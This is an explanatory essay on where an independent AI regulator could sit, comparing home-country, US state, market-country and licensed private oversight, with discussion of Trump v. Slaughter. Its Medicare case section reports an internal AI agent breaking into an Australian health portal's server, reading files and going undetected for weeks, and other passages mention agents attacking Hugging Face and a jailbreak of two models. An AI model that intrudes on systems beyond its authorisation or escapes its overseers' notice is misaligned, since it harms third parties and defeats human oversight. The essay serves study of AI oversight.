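# Where to Locate an Independent AI Regulator

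## What it means to locate a regulator

An AI regulator is a public body that oversees the firms that build AI systems, roughly as a banking supervisor oversees banks. It applies safety rules, checks whether firms follow them, and acts when they don't. It is independent if it can decide against the wishes of the firms it oversees and of the government that created or hosts it.

It is hard to decide where to put an independent AI regulator because AI firms and the people they affect are in different places. Frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, cluster in a few cities and sell almost everywhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that countries outside that cluster must govern models built elsewhere by companies they "cannot license or tax". A developer's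 home country, whose law governs its headquarters and main laboratories, can license and tax it. A market country, where the developer sells but does not have its main base, needs some other form of leverage over it.

### Three senses of location

A regulator's "location" can mean three things. The first is the law it acts under, which determines its power to make a firm hand over information, admit inspectors, change its conduct or pay a penalty. The second is the government it depends on, meaning the one that funds it, appoints and dismisses its head, and can repeal its statute. The third is how far its staff work from the laboratories.

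An ordinary national agency has its offices, legal authority, funding and the firms it oversees in one country, but an AI regulator may not. Suppose Australia rented an office in San Francisco for its inspectors. They would be close to OpenAI, but they would still depend on Australian law and funding, and American law would give them no right to enter the company's premises. A US federal agency in Washington would have American law behind it but would be almost 4,000 kilometres from those premises. A treaty body in Geneva would answer to several governments and would also need Switzerland to let its staff into the country. Switzerland would then be a host government, meaning one on whose territory, law or money a regulator depends, whether or not it had any special interest in AI.

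An argument about one sense of location often doesn't apply to the others. Someone who wants the regulator away from Silicon Valley, so that its staff don't spend their weekends with the engineers they inspect, is arguing about distance, and putting it in Ohio would be enough. Someone who wants the regulator out of the White House's reach is arguing about dependence, which an office in Ohio would not reduce.

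### Two kinds of independence

A body can be independent of firms without being independent of government, and vice versa. Under the scheme that the Australian government announced in November 2026, a new regulator would impose penalties, while the country's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would assess the safety of models, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* in *Information Age*, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Such an institute can be quite independent of OpenAI as long as no developer funds or staffs it, but it can't be independent of the government because it is part of the government. A testing body that developers funded by subscription, under a charter no minister could amend, would be independent of politicians, but the developers could cut off its funding whenever they liked.

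A regulator's loss of independence from firms is usually called capture. The regulator drifts toward the interests of the firms it oversees through money, jobs, social ties or reliance on their information. This can happen without bribery. An inspector may hope to work at a laboratory in two years, or an agency may learn about a model's behaviour only from its maker and gradually come to see risk as the maker does. Political control is a different failure, in which the regulator loses its independence from government. This happens if a president orders an agency to drop a case, even if the firm never asked for this.

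Dependence on a government can also expose a regulator to AI firms' interests, even if it takes no money from them. Information Age reports that the Australian government is encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia, believing this would give the authorities more "access and influence" with them. A ministry that courts a firm's investment has a reason to treat it leniently, and a testing institute inside that ministry could feel pressure to do the same without ever speaking to the firm. There is no evidence that this has happened in Australia.

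Maximising a regulator's independence from government would also be a mistake, because some of its dependence on government is democratic accountability. If no elected person can dismiss or defund a regulator, it can go badly wrong without anyone being able to correct it.

### What an overseer has to do

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) named three building blocks for overseeing frontier models: processes for setting safety standards, reporting rules that let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make firms comply. They thought industry self-regulation was an important first step but probably insufficient. For compliance, they considered a supervisory authority with power to identify and punish breaches, and licensing, under which a firm would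 need permission to deploy a model, or even to develop it.

In day-to-day terms an overseer has five jobs, and each one leans on location differently:

- It must obtain information, such as incident reports, test results and logs. A firm can send these across any border, if it wants to or has to.
- It must test models, preferably with deeper access than a customer gets. The firm can grant that access remotely, and can also withhold it.
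- It must inspect, which means checking inside the firm that what the firm reported is true. The right to enter a building comes from the law of the place where the building stands.
- It must be able to order a halt. A market country can stop sales on its own territory, but a training run in another country is much harder for it to stop.
- It must penalise, and for that the firm needs to have something within the regulator's grasp, whether assets, staff or customers it would hate to lose.

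Few bodies outside the developers' home countries can do all of this. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, as those rules stood on 30 July 2026, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. These governments can often examine a model, but almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Outside the European Union, which has its own AI Office for general-purpose models, no jurisdiction in the sample requires a developer to have its model evaluated.

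### Where the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs a short drive south. The main Chinese developers work from Beijing and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Most of the top models are built in the United States and China.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. British law therefore governs the premises where much of the research happens, while the people who can overrule the laboratory are subject to American law. Mistral AI, in Paris, has foreign investors but no foreign parent company. Schwab and colleagues treat it and Canada's Cohere as boundary cases. Both firms train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither has reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, the threshold the study borrows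 from a Californian statute. By that measure, France is not yet a home country in the full sense, though it may become one.

### The Medicare case

In 2026, an incident in Australia involving an American firm and an Australian government website tested nearly all of this. At the time, no regulator anywhere was clearly responsible for what happened between them.

Before dawn on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what it did next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.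 It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the agent found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without a private account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

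OpenAI did not notice the breach for almost eight weeks. It found it on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), and its security team had written it up internally by 12 August, Canberra time. OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it had begun after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. About a month later, at 2.42 am Canberra time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there saw the email until the following afternoon, and the agency did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email arrived.

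Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and ordered an urgent review. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae, he said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours.

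The direct harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI told the magazine in September that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government's review also found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Outsiders have to take that finding partly on trust, because the government has released the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Still, nothing public contradicts the finding, and the government had little motive to play down an episode it was using to justify new laws.

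The case is useful mostly for its timeline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know for roughly the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days without telling the Australian government. The last nine days passed inside that government. A legal duty to report incidents would have targeted the 29-day delay. Shortening the 54 days would have required someone to monitor the agent while it ran, whether OpenAI's own staff or an outsider with access to its systems. Australia could have fixed the nine-day delay by checking its inbox more closely, and the location of an AI regulator has little bearing on it.

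### Four questions from the case

The episode raises four questions to ask about any proposed regulator. Who can compel the firm? Who can dismiss or defund the regulator? Who can see inside the firm? And who is harmed without having a say?

Australia had few means of compulsion. Firms had full discretion over whether to disclose such an incident, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, though OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. It is also unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. The planned regulator would enforce standards on every frontier company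 that wants to operate in Australia, so its power would come from control over access to the Australian market. That power fits this case awkwardly because the agent that got into the portal was not a product on sale in Australia or anywhere else. OpenAI would have to care about the rule because it sells other things to Australians, but a developer with no Australian business could do the same damage and ignore the rule.

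An AI company's home government can restrict who uses its models. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

Who can dismiss or defund the regulator may matter just as much. Australia's regulator does not exist yet, and the government plans to put its legislation to parliament in 2027. The country is already under pressure from abroad. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had criticised Canberra over its social media ban for children under 16 and other rules for technology firms. If a trade dispute made a fine against an American developer inconvenient, a minister might try to remove the official who was about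 to impose it. Some regulators have removal protection, a rule that their head can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Even with that protection, a government could obstruct the regulator less visibly by cutting its budget.

The most uncomfortable part of the Medicare case is how little the government could see inside the firm. Australian systems did not detect the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The government first learned what had happened from OpenAI, which alone held the records. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the October hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That may well be right, but Anthropic, too, was reporting on a search of its own logs, and relying on firms for this kind of information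 is one way a regulator can be captured. Even a regulator with a strict statute and complete security of tenure could still know only what developers chose to look for.

That leaves the people who bear harm without a say. The agent reached the files of an insurance scheme that covers all Australians, including those who have never used an OpenAI product, and none of them had any influence over how OpenAI supervised its tests. Users outside the United States lost access to Anthropic's two models because of a directive they had no say in, so foreigners can have as little say when a home government acts forcefully as when it does nothing. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, makes a more general complaint in a declaration that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed by 23 November 2026. It objects that countries without major AI laboratories are building AI into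 public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how developers make or release it.

Governments could locate an AI regulator in one of four ways. The firms' home country could run it, which for most of the developers at issue means the US federal government. A US state could run it, most obviously California, either alone or with other states through an interstate compact, a binding agreement between states that can create a joint agency. The countries where the firms sell could each regulate from their own territory, using access to their customers as leverage. Or several countries could set up a joint regulator and share its cost and control.

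## The case for a regulator in the firms' home country

A frontier developer that dislikes a foreign regulator can stop selling in that country, but it can't so easily leave the country where its laboratories and engineers are. A home government can stop a training run, get a warrant to inspect the laboratories, and summon the engineer who knows why a test went wrong. If she refuses to answer, a court can jail her. If an American developer found that a half-trained model was breaking into other companies' servers, an American regulator with the right statute could have the run stopped that afternoon. A Japanese regulator could threaten to ban the finished model from sale in Japan, perhaps a year later.

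The case also rests on the need for secrecy. A thorough examination exposes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's consent. A home government already has cleared staff, secure buildings and criminal penalties for leaks, as well as its own reasons to keep the weights from rivals. If twenty governments each demanded the same access, a developer could fairly object that each one added another place from which the weights could be stolen.

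Some of the firms that a national regulator would oversee want one. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, two months after Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, has also appealed to Washington. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) endorses a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as it comes through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some members of Congress want national rules for commercial reasons. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The developers' support counts for somewhat less because a single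 national law could free them from stricter state laws, but their argument about territory holds whatever their motives.

### What Washington has now

The US government has set up several bodies and schemes for AI, but none can compel a developer to do anything. Two bills in Congress would change that.

| Body or scheme | Power over developers | Place in government | Who can dismiss its head |
|---|---|---|---|
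| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; tests models by agreement | Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure |
| Model reviews under Executive Order 14409 | None; firms volunteer for review | National Security Agency (NSA), with other departments | The president |
| White House Accord | None; firms hire their own auditors | Outside government | It has no head |
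| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own; coordinates and advises | White House task force | The president |
| Under secretary for AI security (House bill) | Would license auditors; the commerce secretary could suspend development | Commerce Department | The president |
| Advanced AI evaluation program (Senate bill) | Would make testing a condition of deployment | Energy Department | The energy secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure |

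The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the nearest thing to a technical inspectorate. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop notes that Congress has never formally authorised it, so a later secretary could presumably close it about as easily as Lutnick renamed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with it voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The center could not compel any of them to continue.

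Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

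The public can't see how these reviews work. In late July the White House was showing a draft of the framework to the leading laboratories and collecting their comments, according to press reports summarised in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September, 28 groups, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture". The letter doesn't show that capture has happened, but firms that help write confidential rules for themselves are well placed to shape them.

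The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker still. Each company promises technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. No court can enforce the accord, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

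Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend a role for the federal government. Its charter includes finding ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, so the force brings no new powers. It is also meant to keep America ahead in AI. Clayton sees no conflict between the two jobs, and in an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said of early aviation, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." That precedent is awkward for him, because in 1996 Congress removed the promotion of aviation from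 the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate after critics argued that it conflicted with safety.

Congress has stronger proposals before it. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would create an under secretary of commerce to license private organisations that assess developers. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that an earlier discussion draft of the bill would have given auditors full access to a large developer's records, staff and systems every six months, and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

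A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further on access. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before deployment, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Neither bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In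 The New Congress*, 2026).

Both bills would give their powers to a cabinet department, whose head the president can dismiss at any time. Congress used to have an alternative, the independent commission, whose members the president could not dismiss at will. Such a commission has been much harder to create since June 2026.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices competition and consumer protection. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and by statute a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse them of any of these things, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued.

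A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same agency. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the FTC without giving a statutory cause, and the Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that Congress could protect the commission's members from removal by the president because the commission did not exercise executive power and its work resembled that of a legislature and a court. The Supreme Court put Slaughter's reinstatement on hold and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

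On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. Today the FTC writes rules with the force of law, investigates firms and rules against them in its own proceedings, and sues for penalties in federal court. Roberts held that all of this is executive power. The 1935 decision had rested on the opposite premise, and the majority overruled what was left of it.

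The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the line of the opinion that matters most for AI, which is that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An AI regulator that could order OpenAI to change how it tests its agents would therefore be exercising executive power.

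Roberts had a serious argument about accountability. Voters who are angry about how the government uses its power should know whom to blame and be able to remove that person. If a protected commission approved a model that then crippled a hospital network, the president could truthfully say that he had no control over the commission, and voters would have nobody to punish. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, answered that Congress has created agencies of this kind since 1887, and that the constitution has no clause about removal. She also complained that the majority had left the ruling's limits unclear.

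Those limits might still leave room for an independent AI agency. The Court left in place the idea that a body which "exercises no part of the executive power" need not answer to the president in this way. It also treated the Federal Reserve as a separate case, because the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control.

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, a separate case about a Federal Reserve governor. Commentators disagree about what it held. The Congressional Research Service takes it to uphold removal protection for the Fed's governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case before it fired her. On either reading, the case does little to help an AI agency, which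 could not cite the early American banks as a precedent for regulating training runs.

### What an independent federal agency could still do

Congress could most safely protect a regulator's members from removal by the president if the regulator only investigated and reported. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as an aid to Congress's own work. An AI investigation board could test the models that firms gave it, reconstruct an incident and publish what it found, and no president could fire its members for embarrassing a developer. It could not make rules, issue orders or impose fines. It might also lack the power to compel evidence, because forcing a firm to surrender its logs looks much like executing a mandate against a private party, though the Court didn't settle that point. Without that power,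 the board would depend on developers' goodwill, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does now.

A specialised AI court is another possibility. The justices expressly left open whether Congress can protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. Protected judges could decide whether a developer had broken its safety duties, and could perhaps set the penalty, but they would have to wait for someone to bring a case. If the president could fire the official who brings cases at will, the president could spare a firm by telling that official not to file.

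Congress might instead limit the removal of a chief inspector inside a department. Lawyers call such an official an inferior officer, meaning one who works under a superior whom the president appoints. Older decisions allowed limits on the removal of some inferior officers, though the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question. Even if they survive, a commerce secretary could overrule the inspector.

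According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a different kind of regulator, a watchdog for frontier models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the brokers' fees fund it. A president doesn't appoint the head of such a body and can't directly fire him. But a public agency must still review the body's decisions and give them legal force, and the president can fire the people who run that agency. AI developers would presumably pay for an AI version, so it would gain some independence from the White House by depending on the firms.

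Putting AI supervision inside the Federal Reserve would be clever but probably wouldn't work. The Court's exception covers the Fed only "to the extent" that it follows its historical tradition, and lawyers for a future president would point out that this tradition doesn't include inspecting data centres.

The last design keeps all the regulator's powers but gives up its members' protection from removal. Congress could create an ordinary regulatory commission and constrain it with procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes that would require the consent of at least one member from the minority party. Such rules could stop a president from turning the commission against a company he disliked, but they could not make it act against a company he favoured. He could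 fire the members who wanted to act, and if too few remained for a decision, the rules themselves would keep the commission idle. Removal protection guards against both kinds of interference, and the kind that procedure can't prevent may matter more for AI, because the usual fear is that a regulator will do too little.

Unless the Court changes course, Congress can create an AI agency with the power to halt a training run, or one whose head the president can't fire, but probably not one with both that power and that protection.

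### The Fable 5 directive

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market without a dedicated agency. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Anthropic received an export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive's ban on foreign nationals covered even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for all users for 18 days.

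This is very strong evidence of what a home country can do. The US government got a product with users all over the world taken offline without having to pass a law or go to court. An Australian or South Korean regulator could have blocked the models only within its own borders.

It's less clear that the directive made anyone safer. According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards, and it reviewed a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company wanted its products back, so its account needs some caution. But the directive treated users differently by nationality, which is an odd way to deal with a dangerous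 model, since an American criminal could have exploited the jailbreak as easily as a French one. The rule makes more sense as an attempt to keep a strategic technology out of foreign hands. Foreigners might still have benefited if the danger was real, since hackers who used the models could have attacked them too.

Hardly anyone outside the executive branch could review the decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts them from the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions. Anthropic might have raised constitutional claims, but a court could easily have taken longer than 18 days to hear them, and a customer in Nairobi would have had even weaker grounds for a challenge. Lau and colleagues report that the administration itself lifted the controls around the end of June, ending what they call a "standoff".

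The episode is a reason to distrust a home government, but it may also be the best argument for a home-country regulator. The US government has this power whether or not Congress ever creates an AI agency. A statute could at least require it to give written reasons, apply a technical standard and allow an appeal. Anthropic asked for much the same in its objection, while accepting that the government should be able to block a model.

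### China's version

China has given its home regulator much more legal power over developers than any US AI body has over OpenAI. The main regulator of generative AI there, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can also require the company to explain its training data.

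China has the strictest home regulator in the world, but it is not independent of the government and was not designed to be. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so inspectors check a chatbot's politics as well as its safety. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they give little protection to a Brazilian who uses a Chinese model.

An American regulator would also depend on the head of government, but Congress could subpoena it and a court could strike down many of its orders. Voters can also replace the people in charge, as they did in both chambers of Congress in November. A Chinese developer has no comparable way to contest an order that the party leadership wants. The difference is smaller for people outside both countries, because they vote in neither.

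### The Medicare case under a home-country regulator

The US government could have compelled OpenAI to explain how its agent got into the Australian Medicare portal. It could have seized the logs, questioned the staff and, with a statute like the FRONTIER Act, suspended the training run. In practice, no federal AI body had a duty to investigate. The reviews under Executive Order 14409 cover models that a developer is about to share with outsiders, but this agent was internal. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecutors in such cases generally have to prove intent, and OpenAI didn't know about the breach for almost eight weeks.

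The law proposed in the Obernolte and Trahan draft might not have covered the breach either. It would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the US government. It defined catastrophic risk as a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, and an agent that read some file names and left a test file on a server fell far below that threshold. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach promptly, the report would have gone to US officials, who would have had to decide whether and when to tell the Australian government.

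A home-country regulator would be best placed to see inside the firm. An inspector in San Francisco with access to live training runs might have noticed the agent on the day, whereas an Australian regulator would have needed OpenAI's permission to look. That access matters a lot because OpenAI's failure to notice the agent accounted for the longest part of the delay.

The president could dismiss that inspector's boss. WLRN reports that Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". An official who wanted to fine OpenAI for a small intrusion in Canberra would have had to take that view into account. Another president might take a harder line, but Australians would have no vote in choosing one. Roberts defended the president's power to fire regulators because it makes them answer to the people, meaning the American people. The people whose health insurer the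 agent broke into could complain only through their own government, which would have to ask Washington for help.

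## The case for US states, alone or joined by compact

A US state can give its regulator both power over developers and a head whom the president can't fire. Congress probably can't combine the two after *Trump v. Slaughter*. That ruling concerns officials who use federal executive power, whereas California's attorney general uses the state's executive power and is elected by its voters.

California also has much of the legal reach that makes a home country attractive. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, and Californian courts can enforce searches and subpoenas there. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would escape some of this reach, but it would still have to follow Californian law to sell to Californians, and few companies would give up the largest state economy. In *California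 cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026), Axios expects AI companies to treat the state's rules as a de facto national standard for the same reason.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, which is based in the state, to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. He didn't need federal permission. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years, so a state regulator is better judged by what it can require of developers beforehand.

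### What California, New York and Illinois can demand

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on the risks of their models. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

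The emergency office has its headquarters near Sacramento, under two hours' drive from San Francisco. The governor appoints its director and the legislature funds it. The attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A fine of that size would have little effect on a frontier developer's finances.

SB 53 lets the state read what developers write about themselves but doesn't let it order a halt. In November, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed adding that power. Officials could stop a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The panel would also make independent testing compulsory and cut the reporting deadline to 48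 hours. Newsom wants the legislature to pass the proposals within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

New York has less of the industry but has built something closer to a regulator. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance supervisor. The department works from New York City and Albany, and the governor appoints its superintendent with the state senate's consent. Large developers pay for the office through compulsory fees, so they can't punish it by withholding money. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the office can write rules. The elected attorney general can seek penalties of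 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The large developers have offices in New York City, but their headquarters and most of their senior researchers are elsewhere.

Illinois has even less of the industry. No frontier developer has its headquarters there, and a state inspector from Chicago would have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. But SB 315 will require developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and a private auditor doesn't need a right of entry, because a developer that refused access would be breaking the law. The state's attorney general, who is elected by Illinois voters and funded from the state budget, normally enforces laws of this kind.

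### Can a state afford to be strict?

California relies on tax revenue from the people it would be regulating. Its budget depends heavily on income tax from high earners, many of them paid partly in technology shares, so a bad year for AI companies could lead to cuts to Californian schools. The executive order that calls for tougher rules opens with the claim that the state "dominates AI innovation". Developers can also threaten to leave, and such threats can be real. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, and although his complaint wasn't about AI rules, a governor considering such rules would remember it.

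California's record before 2026 gives this worry some support. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill. He objected that it would apply strict standards to large models without adequately considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A January 2026 version of SB 813, a bill about private AI auditors, would have created a state AI safety commission, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows. The version Newsom signed in September does not include the commission.

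Legislators could have had honest reasons for each of these retreats, and there is no evidence that tax revenue motivated them. But economists who compared state and federal examiners of the same American banks found the state examiners more lenient, as the argument about local dependence predicts.

Since the summer of 2026, California has instead become stricter with AI companies. Newsom's order came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it cites agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. CalMatters says he is widely expected to run for president, so he may now gain more from confronting AI companies than from protecting them. That favors strictness for now, but a regulator isn't very independent if its strictness depends on a governor's career plans.

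Elected enforcers are also vulnerable because they need campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The prospect of similar opposition could deter an attorney general seeking re-election from enforcing AI laws.

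### Licensed private overseers

A state might avoid some of these problems by licensing private companies to oversee AI developers and letting each developer choose its overseer. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this a regulatory market. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI developer that would be a customer of these companies.

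The argument for licensed private regulators is that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, and that if they leave the job to industry, companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. Under this scheme, the government would decide on an outcome, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of reaching it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. A private regulator would devise tests for this and show the government that they worked. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey its requirements. The government would audit the regulators and could revoke the licence of any that failed.

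A private regulator could hold licences from many governments at once. Illinois and Australia could each set the outcomes they require and license the same company, which would send one team to inspect a laboratory for both. A government far from San Francisco could then have laboratories there inspected without stationing its own inspectors there.

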